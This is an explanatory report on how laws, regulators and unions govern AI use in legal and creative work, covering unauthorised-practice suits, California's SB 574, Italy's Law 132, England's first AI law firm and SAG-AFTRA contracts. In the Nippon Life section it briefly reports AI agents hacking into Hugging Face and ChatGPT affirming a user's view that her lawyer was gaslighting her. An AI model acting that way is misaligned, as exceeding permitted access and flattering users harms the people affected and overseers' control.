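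The bans cover legal advice however the seller produces it, so they can apply to software even if they don't mention it. Courts applied them to computer programs long before generative AI. Fraser's *California SB 574* cites case law more than 15 years old under which a program that suggested customised answers for court filings was practising law in California. In Texas, a federal judge ruled in 1999 that *Quicken Family Lawyer*, a package of fill-in legal forms, broke the state's ban. Within months, legislators exempted software that clearly stated that it was no substitute for a lawyer.

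### Free advice on a debt form

Upsolve, a non-profit, wants to train people who are not lawyers, such as the Reverend John Udo-Okon, to help New Yorkers sued by debt collectors. About a quarter of the cases filed in the state's courts are consumer debt claims, and a defendant who does not respond properly loses by default, according to Shapiro and Burrus's *Amicus Brief*. The state provides a simple answer form, and Upsolve's volunteers would tell each defendant, for free, which defences to raise on it. New York's rules forbid non-lawyers from giving this advice, so Upsolve sued the attorney general, Letitia James, arguing that the First Amendment protects it. The case matters for software because a chatbot similarly gives unlicensed advice about an individual's lawsuit.

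Upsolve won at first, when Judge Paul Crotty blocked the state from enforcing the rules against it. He thought they regulated speech according to its content, which made them hard to defend. In September 2025 an appeals court lifted his order in an opinion by Judge Richard Sullivan (2025). The court agreed that the rules restricted speech but considered them neutral about its content, so New York had to show only that they served an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Judge Lewis Kaplan applied that easier test and dismissed the suit on 6 March 2026.

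Kaplan distinguished general advice from individual advice. Upsolve could post its entire training guide online, including when to raise each defence, but could not tell a specific person what to do, according to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026). Volunteers could also qualify for an exemption after two semesters of law school if an approved, lawyer-run programme supervised them. Without hearing any evidence, Kaplan concluded that Upsolve's assurance that its advice would be reliable was "beside the point", because the rules only had to make sense for the typical person giving such advice.

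Upsolve's lawyers sent the ruling to the Supreme Court in *Supplemental Brief of Petitioners* (McNamara and Sanz, 2026) while the justices were considering whether to take the case. The justices declined on 30 March (Bloomberg Law, *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group's Free Speech Suit*, 2026), a day before they ruled for the therapist in *Chiles v. Salazar*. The dispute has since returned to the appeals court, which must decide whether New York needs evidence that advice like Upsolve's harms anyone. If New York does not, the monopoly could remain after the danger that justified it is gone, much as South Carolina's ban on the online eye test remained after the FDA cleared the test.

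The Cato Institute's *Upsolve v. James* argues that established lawyers championed these restrictions to limit competition. The NAACP supported Upsolve, but a coalition of legal-aid organisations, consumer-law experts and civil rights groups backed the state, according to Public Citizen's *Second Circuit Vacates Preliminary Injunction Against Application of Unlawful Practice Law*. Legal-aid lawyers do not charge their clients, so they would not lose fees to Upsolve, and at least some of the fear of bad advice is therefore probably sincere.

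### Two start-ups under threat

DoNotPay, an American company that began by helping drivers contest parking tickets, dropped its plan to use AI in court before there was any ruling on it. Its founder, Joshua Browder, had planned to have AI argue a traffic case before a judge on 22 February 2023. He called it off in January, saying state bar prosecutors had threatened that he could go to jail for six months, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *The Rise of the Robot Lawyer*. The company also withdrew other legal products, including defamation letters and divorce agreements.

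The US Federal Trade Commission's case against DoNotPay, announced in September 2024, was about its marketing claims, not practising law without a licence. The Commission alleged that the company had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, warn past subscribers and stop claiming to perform like a real lawyer unless it had evidence. The Commission made the order final in February 2025.

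The order works like title protection, since DoNotPay may keep selling legal documents as long as it describes them honestly. In the spring of 2026, New York legislators were advancing a related bill that would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let users sue, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

The Israel Bar Association has tried to shut down an AI service for appealing traffic and parking tickets. David Popovich launched the app, LoFrayer (roughly "not a sucker"), in 2026. Users scan a ticket and answer questions, and the app writes an appeal, which they can file themselves for free or through the app for 35 shekels. Within weeks of the launch, the Bar's Committee for the Defense of the Profession demanded that Popovich take the site down permanently within three days or face an application for an injunction. Neither side had gone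 to court when Globes' *Lawyers threaten startup offering AI parking ticket appeals* reported the dispute on 9 June.

Popovich asked why the Bar did not sue Google, whose Gemini chatbot also helps people with legal claims. The committee's chair, Yosef Weitzman, answered that consulting Gemini is "like consulting his neighbor", while LoFrayer is a business that stands in for a lawyer. The comparison would not work in Illinois, where a neighbour who drafted someone's court papers would be breaking the law. It also exempts Gemini, which has far more users. Weitzman mentioned a lawyer who handles such cases and complained of losing clients to the app, which sounds as if the Bar were protecting lawyers' income. But Popovich challenged the Bar to produce a single invoice from a lawyer for appealing a 250-shekel ticket. If none exists, the Bar is protecting lawyers' exclusive right to do this work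 more than their income.

### An insurer sues OpenAI

The insurer Nippon Life Insurance Company of America brought the best-known case against a large AI developer. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim with Nippon in January 2024 and signed away her right to pursue it. About a year later, her lawyer told her she could not reopen the case. By Nippon's account, she uploaded the correspondence to ChatGPT, asked whether the lawyer was gaslighting her, and fired her lawyers because its answer was yes. She then used ChatGPT to produce 74 filings in two lawsuits, which included an invented citation.

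On 4 March 2026, Nippon Life (2026) sued OpenAI for practising law without a licence, interfering with the settlement and abusing the court process. The insurer wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages and an order to stop OpenAI from practising law.

In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026). The Illinois statute may help OpenAI because it refers to a "person" who practises without a licence, as Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial* notes. OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT lacks the knowledge and intent that the other two claims require. Nippon replies that a manufacturer is responsible for its tools, and that the intent was OpenAI's own, through the way it trained the model. Nippon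 also argues that OpenAI attributes purposes to its systems, citing OpenAI's account of a swarm of its agents that hacked into Hugging Face, which describes them as "going to extreme lengths" to reach a goal.

Kalish thinks OpenAI is inconsistent in praising ChatGPT as a tool "that advances access to justice" while portraying it as a mere predictor of words. The two positions are easier to reconcile than Kalish suggests, since tax software is useful without intending anything. OpenAI is more vulnerable because it chose to sell a product that gives individual advice. The 1917 ban on corporations practising law fits that conduct better than the older statute does, but Nippon did not rely on the ban, so even a clear win for OpenAI might leave open whether it applies.

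The case was still pending on 9 October 2026. In October 2025, before the suit, OpenAI changed its terms to bar users from seeking tailored legal advice without a licensed professional's involvement. The change moves responsibility to the user but does not stop the chatbot from answering.

The bans exist to protect clients, but Dela Torre, the closest thing to a client here, has not complained. The complaint came from her opponent, whose costs are real. But a court can penalise anyone who makes abusive filings, whether or not a chatbot helped.

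### California's rule on delegation

California's Senate Bill 574, by Senator Thomas Umberg, regulates how lawyers use AI. The Senate first passed it 39 to 0. On 31 August 2026 the Assembly passed an amended version 75 to 0. The Senate agreed to the changes, again by 39 to 0, and Governor Newsom signed the bill on 30 September. The clause that attracted the most attention reads: "An attorney shall not delegate the practice of law to generative artificial intelligence."

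The governor's office presented this as a ban on handing over core legal work such as drafting briefs. Fraser, writing before the final vote, feared an "existential threat" to AI legal tools in the state, because the clause makes no exception for work a lawyer supervises. The statute does not define "delegate" or "the practice of law". Lawyers have long reviewed first drafts prepared by paralegals or from templates.

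The law does not ban AI drafting, however. The full text in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) goes straight on to the duties of an attorney who uses generative AI "to assist in the practice of law". Such an attorney must:

- keep confidential information out of any system that unauthorised people can access
- take reasonable steps to verify AI output and correct errors in any material the attorney uses
- disclose the use of AI to the court for all documents submitted to it.

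Under a separate section, court papers may not contain citations that a responsible attorney has not personally verified, including those an AI provided. These duties would be pointless if AI could not help write the papers. A Californian lawyer may therefore sign a brief drafted by AI after checking it and disclosing the AI's help. The ban most plausibly applies to a lawyer who lets AI advise a client or file a document without exercising their own professional judgement. The State Bar and the courts will have to decide harder cases, such as whether a lawyer who skims forty AI-written contracts in an afternoon is being assisted by AI or delegating the work to it. Fraser also doubts that the legislature has the power to make such rules, since the courts traditionally regulate lawyers.

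The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026) describes the 22 June version of the bill, before it changed considerably in committee over the summer.

| Subject | Version of 22 June | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers handing work to AI | No specific ban | No delegating the practice of law |
| Telling the court about AI | No duty on lawyers | Disclosure for all documents submitted |
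| Citations | Attorney must have read and verified them | Attorney must have verified them |
| Bias | Lawyers must avoid discriminatory use and remove biased or harmful content | Nothing |
| Judges | Must disclose reliance on AI in researching or drafting rulings | The courts' governing council must revisit its existing standard |
| Arbitrators | No delegating decisions, several related bans, full responsibility for the award | No delegating any part of the decision, and disclosure of AI information from outside the record |

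Judges fared best under these changes. They avoided a duty to disclose AI help just as lawyers became subject to one, even though the Los Angeles court is testing an AI clerk for judges and at least nine other states have similar trials.

The law binds lawyers and arbitrators but not AI companies. A Californian can still ask ChatGPT to write her own court papers, and OpenAI can still let her. The law cannot stop clients from doing without a lawyer, which is the kind of substitution small firms have most reason to fear.

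It also doesn't look like the product of a lawyers' campaign. In July the registered supporters were a privacy group, a technology-equity group and SEIU California, a large union, but no bar association. Lawyers had less reason to ask for it, because existing rules already held them responsible for their work. In the same month, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Doubts AI Citation Case Fits Diversion Program*, a State Bar judge explained why she would not send a lawyer accused of using invented AI citations to a more lenient disciplinary programme.

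Professional bodies elsewhere have reached much the same position without legislation. In September, the Israel Bar's ethics committee told the country's 100,000 lawyers that they may use AI as a tool but may not hand it legal decisions (Dobrovitsky 2026, *You Must Not Let AI Agents Run Your Case*). A New York City Bar committee concluded that AI "cannot substitute for professional legal judgment" and wants a national framework for AI rules (Law360, *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*). Like doctors, lawyers want to be free to use AI while keeping the final judgement themselves.

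### The arbitrators' clause

Arbitrators are private judges whom the parties to a dispute agree to obey. Senate Bill 574 is stricter with them than with lawyers, barring them from delegating "any part" of their decision-making to generative AI. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which administers arbitrations, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, warning that well-meant safeguards could impede innovation. It had an obvious reason to object, because in 2025 it introduced an optional AI Arbitrator for construction disputes, trained on more than 1,500 past decisions. Its chief executive, Bridget McCormack, has described a flood of requests.

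This is a useful test of the private-interest theory, which suggests that the AAA should have got its way. The clause passed unanimously over the AAA's objection, the only one registered in July. The AAA did gain from the final law's omission of the June version's ban on giving AI any task that could influence a decision, but the committee thought that most of the deleted wording just repeated the ban on delegation.

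The theory could still hold if the relevant interest group is individual arbitrators rather than the AAA. The AAA runs the service and is not a union of arbitrators, so its position is closer to that of the hospitals that opposed the nurses' bill. Individual arbitrators earn their fees by deciding cases, so they stand to gain from the clause, but no arbitrators' group was among the bill's registered supporters. The people who won protection did not visibly campaign for it, which counts against the organisation explanation.

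Harm is a better explanation here. Courts rarely overturn an arbitrator's award just for being wrong, so a bad decision tends to stand. Legislators may also have felt that a person should judge other people's disputes. The clause may have a loophole, though, because it binds "an arbitrator". If two companies agreed to let software decide their dispute without a human arbitrator, it is unclear that anyone would have delegated anything.

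### Invented citations and people without lawyers

Invented citations are the main evidence of harm behind Senate Bill 574. By the time of the committee's analysis, the researcher Damien Charlotin had documented 1,641 legal decisions about AI-invented content, most often fake citations. In one California case, ChatGPT fabricated 21 of the 23 quotations in a lawyer's brief. Such errors waste the time of judges and opponents, and can lose a client a good case.

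The count is hard to interpret. It isn't expressed as a share of all cases, and courts in the United States alone receive tens of millions a year. It includes people who represented themselves as well as lawyers, and it misses invented citations that nobody noticed. The committee illustrates the danger with GPT-4, a model from 2023, though newer systems can look a case up before citing it. The lawyers in the count were all licensed and evidently still made the mistake. The evidence supports a duty to check citations, which takes little time and which an opponent can easily police, much more strongly than it supports a rule about who may give advice.

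On the other side, many people get no legal help. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, reported in 2022 that low-income Americans received too little help or none for 92% of their civil legal problems. In about three-quarters of civil cases in state courts, at least one side has no lawyer. Without a chatbot's imperfect advice, these people would often have to guess.

People who represent themselves have already started using AI. Two studies that Kalish cites found AI-written text in more than 18% of their filings, a share that has risen every year since ChatGPT appeared. It is less clear how much AI helps them. Dela Torre is a poor example of the access problem, since she had a lawyer and dismissed him for giving correct but unwelcome advice. A chatbot that agrees too readily could lead many people into hopeless lawsuits. It could also help a tenant or debtor who would otherwise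 have lost by default, though such a case would probably not make the news.

Letting cheaper humans into the market has not solved the problem. In 2012 Washington State approved a limited licence for technicians to advise on family law. Applicants needed an associate degree, three exams and 3,000 hours of work under a lawyer's supervision, although the state's lawyers need no such apprenticeship. When the state closed the programme to newcomers, it had 38 active technicians and more than 26,000 lawyers. The lawyers who ran the state bar had twice rejected the idea of such a licence. Five other states have since issued limited licences.

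### How well can lawyers resist?

A December 2025 essay on LessWrong, an online forum that often discusses AI, argued that lawyers are unusually able to resist automation. The argument has considerable merit. The ban on unauthorised practice is broad and already in force, so lawyers only have to defend it. Judges, nearly all of whom are lawyers, interpret the ban, and many legislators are lawyers too. DoNotPay's retreat shows that a letter from a state bar can be enough to deter a small company.

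But the monopoly has never covered self-representation, and chatbots benefit from that exception. Lawyers could police a rival who drafted papers for other people, but they cannot easily stop millions of people from asking a general assistant for help with their own cases. The Israel Bar has openly exempted Gemini, and in the United States an insurer, rather than a bar, sued OpenAI. Texas legislators also showed in 1999 that the public's liking for cheap software can outweigh a profession's objections.

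Lawyers also buy legal AI, and a law firm partner profits if software does work that the firm used to pay associates for. A profession can hardly unite against a technology that makes its senior members richer, and most bar rules allow its use. The essay's thesis holds up well for court appearances, signatures and responsibility, but much less well for the hours of work that provide most lawyers' incomes. Much also depends on the state's choices. Italy's national AI law includes a human-decision rule for professionals, while England has authorised a law firm that provides its service through AI.

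### Junior lawyers and paralegals

The rules require a qualified lawyer to answer for the work, regardless of who or what wrote the first draft. For example, a firm might file 200 briefs a year, each needing 25 hours from an associate and five from a partner. At 1,800 hours a year per associate, the drafting is full-time work for nearly three associates. If AI writes the drafts and the partner spends eight hours on each brief instead of five, the firm needs 600 more partner hours a year and no associates for this work. The firm would still comply fully with Senate Bill 574.

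Something like this may be happening in Israel. According to *AI Attorneys* (Dobrovitsky, 2026), the speed of AI has hurt trainees and junior lawyers there first, and some have become redundant. Clients now ask why their lawyer's line of defence differs from the one Claude or Gemini suggested. Israel also requires a period of supervised training before admission to the Bar, so if firms take fewer trainees, fewer people can become lawyers. Established lawyers would then face less competition, which gives them little reason to defend training places.

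California's citation rule leaves paralegals slightly worse off. They have traditionally checked citations, but an attorney responsible for the filing must now personally verify each one. In July, legislators planned to let a filing attorney certify that another attorney under their supervision had read the cases, but the final text omits that option.

Paralegals are in the weakest position of any legal workers. The ban on unauthorised practice stops them from selling legal advice directly to the public, so they can work only under lawyers, who are free to replace them with software.

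## Italy and England: two rules for the professions

Lawyers in Italy and England belong to old, well-regarded professions and do much the same work, but in 2025 they came under very different rules on AI. In May the regulator of solicitors in England and Wales authorised a law firm whose service is an AI system. In September Italy's parliament limited AI to a supporting role in all the professions. Firms in both countries could buy the same models, so the difference probably has more to do with institutions than with technology.

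### What Article 13 requires

Article 13 of Italy's Law 132 of 2025, in force since October of that year, allows AI in the "intellectual professions" only for instrumental and supporting tasks, and requires the professional's own intellectual work to predominate. Professionals must also inform clients about the AI systems they use, in clear, simple and complete language. This disclosure is meant to preserve trust between professional and client, according to the official text in Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025).

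Article 13 gives no measure of predominance. Suppose AI writes a 60-page structural report in four minutes and an engineer spends two hours checking it. The engineer did 97% of the work measured by time, but almost none measured by pages. A disciplinary panel might instead ask who made the important choices, which would be harder to prove either way. Fabiano (2025, *Alcune note su intelligenza artificiale e professioni intellettuali*) expects delicate problems in applying the new rules because of the peculiar nature of professional services.

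The article sets no penalty either, so enforcement probably depends on clients who sue and on the professions' disciplinary bodies. Like California's rule on delegation, it binds only professionals. Article 3 of the same law rules out obligations for AI systems beyond those in the European Union's AI Act, and Italians can still ask a chatbot about their taxes or divorce.

### Who counts as a professional

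Under Article 2229 of Italy's Civil Code, other laws determine which intellectual professions require registration on an official roll. Anyone who does such work without registering cannot sue for the fee and may be committing a crime.

A professional order keeps each roll. The orders are public bodies with compulsory membership, and the members elect their leaders. Each order writes its profession's code of ethics, disciplines those who break it, and represents the profession to the government. Italy has more than two dozen orders and similar colleges, including those for lawyers, doctors, engineers, journalists, social workers and land surveyors.

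Article 13 does not mention the professional rolls, so it is uncertain whether it covers professions that have no order. A 2013 law recognises self-employed professions of this kind, such as translation, and a freelance translator could argue that she too provides intellectual work under the Code. *Impatto della Legge 132/2025* (2025), a note from C3I, the engineers' committee on information engineering, gives only examples that have an order, namely lawyers, engineers, architects and doctors. Cashiers, call-centre agents and most employed programmers fall outside the article on either reading.

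| Group | What Law 132 keeps for people |
|---|---|
| Judges and prosecutors | Every decision on interpreting the law, weighing facts and evidence, and issuing rulings |
| Doctors | The decision in prevention, diagnosis and treatment |
| Public officials | Decision-making power, and sole responsibility for the outcome |
| Intellectual professions | The larger part of the intellectual work |
| Other workers | Nothing, but employers must tell them when they use AI |

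Other workers also get an observatory at the labour ministry to monitor AI's effects on employment. Its members are unpaid, and it receives no new funding.

The harm explanation fits the protection for judges and doctors fairly well, since their mistakes can take away people's liberty or lives, but it does not fit the protection for the intellectual professions. A train driver's error can kill many people, yet train drivers get only a notice, while a freelance journalist gets the same rule as a structural engineer. In software, the rule may even differ for people doing the same work. Italy has a roll for information engineers, but anyone may write programs without joining it. If two freelancers build the same booking system, the one on the roll must keep her own work predominant, while the one who never registered can argue that the rule does not apply to him.

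Article 13 comes closer to a direct test of the status explanation than any American law, because it draws its boundary by legal standing and nobody had to show that AI did the protected work badly. The result supports the explanation only partly. University professors have great prestige, but Article 13 does not protect their teaching because they have no professional order. It does cover agricultural technicians, who have an order but much less prestige. Protection depends on having won state recognition in the past, which owes something to prestige but also to organisation, as with the American state associations that campaigned for licences.

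Moral concern about work does not explain the boundary either. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV signed an encyclical on AI that describes work as central to a person's fulfilment and calls for human supervision of automated decisions (Orlando and Zampone 2026, in *Diritto e nuove tecnologie*). The encyclical came too late to influence the law, but a legislature moved by this view of work would have had no reason to protect only occupations with a professional order.

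### The orders' part, and the decree of 2026

It is unclear how much the orders lobbied for Article 13. The law began as a government bill, which the prime minister and the justice minister sent to the Senate in May 2024 (Senato della Repubblica, *Disposizioni e delega al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, 2025). The justice ministry supervises most of the orders, so they had a permanent channel to one of the bill's two sponsors and may not have needed a public campaign like the one Illinois's social workers ran.

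The orders have since written guidelines for technical professionals, which Meo (2025) describes in *Intelligenza Artificiale*. The doctors' federation, FNOMCeO, sent its local presidents a circular on the health article (*Comunicazione n. 92*, 2025). Its heading was "Atto medico" (medical act), the term for what only a doctor may do.

The main follow-up is Legislative Decree 179 of 2026, in force since 23 October. National professional councils have six months to require a minimum number of training hours on AI, according to professione Architetto's *IA, cosa cambia per i professionisti con il Dlgs* (2026). The government has a year to revise the official fee scales, including those it uses to price public contracts for architecture and engineering.

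The fee scales may matter more to professionals' incomes than Article 13 does. Under a law of 2023, banks, insurers, larger companies and public bodies must pay professionals fairly, which in practice means in line with these scales. Suppose a scale sets €4,000 for a job that used to take 40 hours, and AI cuts it to ten. If the scale stays the same, the professional's hourly income rises from €100 to €400, and competitors cannot bid it down for these clients. Lovén's argument that licence-holders will keep the savings from AI lacks this explanation of how they could do so. Whether they do depends on how the scales are revised. The revision must take account of how risky the AI systems are under the law's classification, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, l’impatto sui compensi professionali degli avvocati* (2026). That could justify higher fees for work with riskier systems,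 or lower fees for work that AI has made quick and safe.

### How England authorised an AI law firm

Garfield.Law is a five-person start-up founded by a City of London lawyer and a quantum physicist. Its AI system helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. At launch, a "polite chaser" letter cost £2, a formal letter before legal action cost £7.50, and the documents that start a claim cost £50, according to Law360's *SRA OKs 1st AI Law Firm*.

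The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) examined the firm's processes before approving it. The SRA's announcement sets out the terms:

- The system may not propose case law, where language models are especially likely to invent things.
- It takes a step only when the client has approved it.
- The firm must check the quality of the work, keep client information confidential and guard against conflicts of interest, with closer oversight of claims in the launch phase.
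- Named solicitors answer for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance.

Like Article 13, these terms keep a human professional responsible, but they set no minimum for how much of the work the professional must do. In Italy, a firm that let software prepare nearly everything would struggle to show a disciplinary panel that its lawyers' work predominated, unless the panel counted only the important choices.

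### The Legal Services Act 2007

Garfield benefited from two features of the Legal Services Act 2007, which governs lawyers in England and Wales. The first is that only six activities need authorisation: appearing in court, conducting litigation, preparing certain property documents, preparing probate papers, notarial work and administering oaths. General legal advice is not on the list, so a chatbot needs no licence to tell a tenant in Leeds how to answer an eviction notice. In most American states, a neighbour who gave the same advice would break the law. Garfield needed the SRA's approval because it starts court claims for its clients.

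The list does not follow risk closely. In the *New Law Journal*, Nelson quotes Stephen Mayson, a scholar of legal regulation, who calls the six activities "historical anachronisms" that often came out of old political bargains. Bad advice about a will can do more damage than a badly administered oath, but only administering the oath requires an authorised person. England's rule is therefore about as arbitrary as Italy's, but it reserves much less work.

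Second, the Act separates regulation from representation. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, used to regulate them too, but it had to leave that role to an independent body, the SRA, whose statutory objectives include promoting competition and improving access to justice. When the SRA approved Garfield, the Law Society's chief executive, Ian Jeffery, called it "a significant milestone" and asked for safeguards, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Safeguards essential in era of AI-driven law* (2025). He had no power to block it. The SRA's chief executive, Paul Philip, said the country "cannot afford to pull up the drawbridge" when so many people struggle to get legal help. The elected leaders of an Italian order would have found that harder to say, because the people who struggle to get legal help do not vote for them.

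A High Court ruling threatened this arrangement in September 2025, a few months after Garfield's approval. The court held that a law firm's unauthorised staff could not conduct litigation even under a solicitor's supervision, which would have made it hard for a firm to argue that software could. The Court of Appeal's *Julia Mazur and another -v- Charles Russell Speechlys LLP, and others* (2026) removed the difficulty in March. Unauthorised people may carry out litigation tasks if an authorised person keeps responsibility for the work and properly directs and supervises it, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court of Appeal confirms unauthorised individuals can lawfully perform tasks* explains. The judges were considering human staff, so applying the decision to software is an inference. One of them, Sir Colin Birss, had earlier praised Garfield as "absolutely at the core of what we can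 do for access to justice".

### Garfield's results and its successors

Garfield won its first trial on 14 May 2026, at Wandsworth County Court in London. A client owed Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance human resources consultant, £7,000. She used Garfield to write the early letters, start the claim and answer the client's counterclaim. A human barrister, Dominic Li, then argued the case at a three-hour hearing, and the judge awarded her the full sum. She had spent around £400, according to Solicitor News' *SRA-regulated AI law firm wins first court case*.

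By then users had started more than 600 claims and recovered £500,000, the Law Gazette reported. That is few claims compared with the more than a million that reach the county courts each year, and one win is little evidence of quality. But winners in the small claims court usually cannot recover their lawyers' fees, so many creditors would otherwise have given up or gone to court alone. In such cases the AI may not replace a solicitor, and Li's case might never have gone to trial without it.

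Other firms have followed, with different amounts of human work:

- **Lawfairy**, which the SRA also authorised in 2025, assesses immigration cases with fixed rules and lets generative AI help only with the interface. An assessment costs £149. Its first completed consumer case, which Rose (2026), in *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm*, describes, was a Swiss man whose human adviser had prepared his visa application in the wrong category. Lawfairy identified the right route and passed him to a solicitor, and he got the visa.
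- **Alecto**, a conveyancing firm, raised £15 million in November 2026 and wants to be Britain's leading provider of property legal services in 2027, according to Rose (2026), in *AI-native conveyancing firm raises £15m in seed funding*.
- **Conclusive Legal** launched the same month and has a solicitor check everything. It charges £12,265, plus the barrister and court fees, to take a typical mid-sized case to trial, as Legal Futures' *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval* (2026) reports.

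The worst known problems have come from lawyers' wider use of AI. According to the Law Gazette, the SRA received 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing between July 2025 and July 2026, and is investigating false citations, poor supervision and breaches of confidentiality. That is a small number for a profession with well over 100,000 practising solicitors, though many errors must go unreported. In August the SRA issued a warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026), to all the firms and individuals it regulates. The ban on Garfield proposing case law addresses false citations more directly than a rule about whose work predominates.

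### What the institutions change

English solicitors have less protection from AI than Italian lawyers despite their similar status, so status alone does not explain the difference. Solicitors have kept their reserved activities and must still answer for the work, but no rule limits how much of it AI may do. England's separation of regulation from representation may explain the difference, but a comparison of two countries cannot prove it. Italy also acted through parliament and England through a single licensing decision, and the English were already used to law firms with outside owners. Still, the English regulator, the SRA, had a legal duty to consider people who could not afford a lawyer, and it used that duty to explain its decision. Its nearest equivalents in Italy were bodies that the professionals themselves elect.

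Neither country protects the work of junior lawyers. Jessica Fitzgerald, who founded Conclusive Legal, describes its AI as the junior lawyer "doing the grunt work". In August 2026 the Italian Senate passed a bill to reform the professional orders that would strengthen protection for trainees, according to Informazione Fiscale's *Riforma delle professioni* (2026). NT+ Lavoro's *Riforma delle professioni, depositati gli emendamenti* (2026) reports that the bill was before the lower house's justice committee by October. Better terms will help the trainees firms still take on, but they also make trainees more expensive compared with software that can write the first draft.

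## Actors, writers and illustrators: consent and pay instead of bans

Actors, screenwriters and illustrators need no licence, and nobody gets hurt when they do their jobs badly. Neither a professional monopoly nor the risk of physical harm therefore explains why American actors and screenwriters have some of the most detailed AI rules of any workers. Their unions won most of these rules through strikes, and nearly all the rules let a studio use AI if it asks, pays or negotiates first. Illustrators, translators and many voice artists have at least as much to fear from AI but no such contracts, so they have turned mainly to copyright law.

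### What actors won in 2023

A digital replica is a computer-made copy of a real performer's voice or likeness. According to the Authors Guild's *SAG-AFTRA Agreement Establishes Important AI Safeguards*, in 2023 Hollywood studios wanted to scan background actors, pay them for half a day and reuse their replicas for any purpose, including training AI. The studios disputed that account at the time. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck for 118 days over AI and pay, and the contract that followed allows replicas under certain conditions.

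According to SAG-AFTRA's member guide *Digital Replicas 101*, before a producer puts a replica in scenes the actor did not perform, the producer must give a "reasonably specific description of the intended use", and the actor must sign or initial that clause separately. Consent covers one identified project, with a narrow exception for sets of films such as trilogies.

The producer must also estimate in good faith how many days the actor would have worked on those scenes, and pay for them. An actor who shoots for four days, and whose replica appears in scenes that would have taken another three, gets seven days' pay. The actor earns residuals too, the payments performers receive when a film or programme is reused. A guest star on a fixed fee may get nothing extra, because the fee would have covered the additional days. For most other actors, a replica saves the studio little in wages, though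 it can still save on crew, sets and travel.

Background actors also got something close to a staffing mandate. The contract already set a minimum number that a production must hire on union terms, and studios may not use replicas to fill those places. If the minimum were 85 and a scene needed a crowd of 300, the studio would have to hire 85 people and could generate the other 215.

Consent is weakest at the moment of hiring, because a producer may turn down an actor who refuses a scan, according to SAG-AFTRA's member bulletin *A.I. Consent* (2024). Shaan Sharma, a board member who voted against the deal, called consent under those conditions "coercion" in the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA leaders defend AI protections* (2023). The union answered that producers had already been demanding scans, and that actors would now at least know in advance. A star can probably refuse and keep the part,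 but an extra who refuses is easy to replace.

### Performers who resemble nobody

A consent right protects a particular person's face or voice. It doesn't cover what the union calls a synthetic performer, a character generated by a studio that doesn't look or sound like any real person. Consent rights could push studios towards synthetic performers, because a replica of an actor costs several days' pay, while a synthetic performer costs only the computing.

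In May 2025, the video game *Fortnite* added a Darth Vader who talked to players in an AI version of the late James Earl Jones's voice. Jones's family had the right to license the voice and agreed to its use, but that right did not protect the other actors who had been earning a living by imitating it in games. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA filed a complaint with the National Labor Relations Board because the company had not bargained over replacing them.

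Under the 2023 film contract, a studio that wanted a synthetic performer only had to notify the union and bargain. The union knew of no widespread plan to use synthetic performers when it published *A.I. Synthetic Performer* (2024). In 2025 a production company launched Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress". Many people expected the union to demand that any production using such a character pay an actor's full wage into a fund. The studios refused this "Tilly Tax", partly because they regarded synthetic performers as hypothetical, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*.

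The 2026 contract has a softer rule, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). Producers declare that they "do not intend" to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. They must show that value even compared with using a digital replica, which would require getting a real actor's consent and paying them. If a producer breaks these commitments, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than an actor would have earned.

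The contract does not define "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that the uncertainty "is itself a deterrent", and that notice, bargaining and arbitration would take about a month. That may be enough to deter studios while few of them want synthetic performers. But a studio that planned to use them regularly could build the month into its schedule, and a few arbitration rulings would settle what the phrase means. The rule also does not cover characters voiced by a live actor, so a studio could apparently avoid it by generating a character's face and body and hiring one person to speak the lines.

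The union also closed several gaps in the rules on replicas:

- A replica made from ordinary footage now counts as one, even if nobody scanned the actor.
- When a studio uses a replica that it did not create through the actor's own employment, it must pay at least the minimum day rate, and residuals where a live performance would earn them.
- Studios will need consent to dub an actor into another language with a replica, for films that start shooting from July 2027.
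- During a strike, studios may not use a replica where the actor could have refused the work.

The strike clause may matter most in the long run, because a union has little leverage if employers can use its members' digital replicas during a strike.

### Generated voices in video games

Video-game performers, many of whom supply only a voice, had to strike separately. SAG-AFTRA called the strike in July 2024, after their old contract had been running on monthly extensions since late 2022, according to Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement*. The union suspended the strike in June 2025 after the companies agreed to guardrails on AI, Michigan Public reported, and 95.04% of voters approved the deal, according to GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA union members approve end of strike with game firms over AI*.

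The agreement runs until October 2028 and prices generated speech by the line, counting about ten words as a line, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*. The company must tell the actor beforehand whether the replica will improvise answers to players, as a chatbot does, and whether it will use slurs or profanity. Within 90 days of a game's release, the company must also report which characters used a replica and how it calculated the pay. Actors would otherwise have little way of knowing how much speech a game had generated. Performers can also suspend their consent to new material during a strike, a right film actors did not secure until the following year.

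These terms leave ordinary tools alone. Companies need no consent to reduce noise, adjust pitch or animate a character by established methods.

### Writers: AI cannot take the credit

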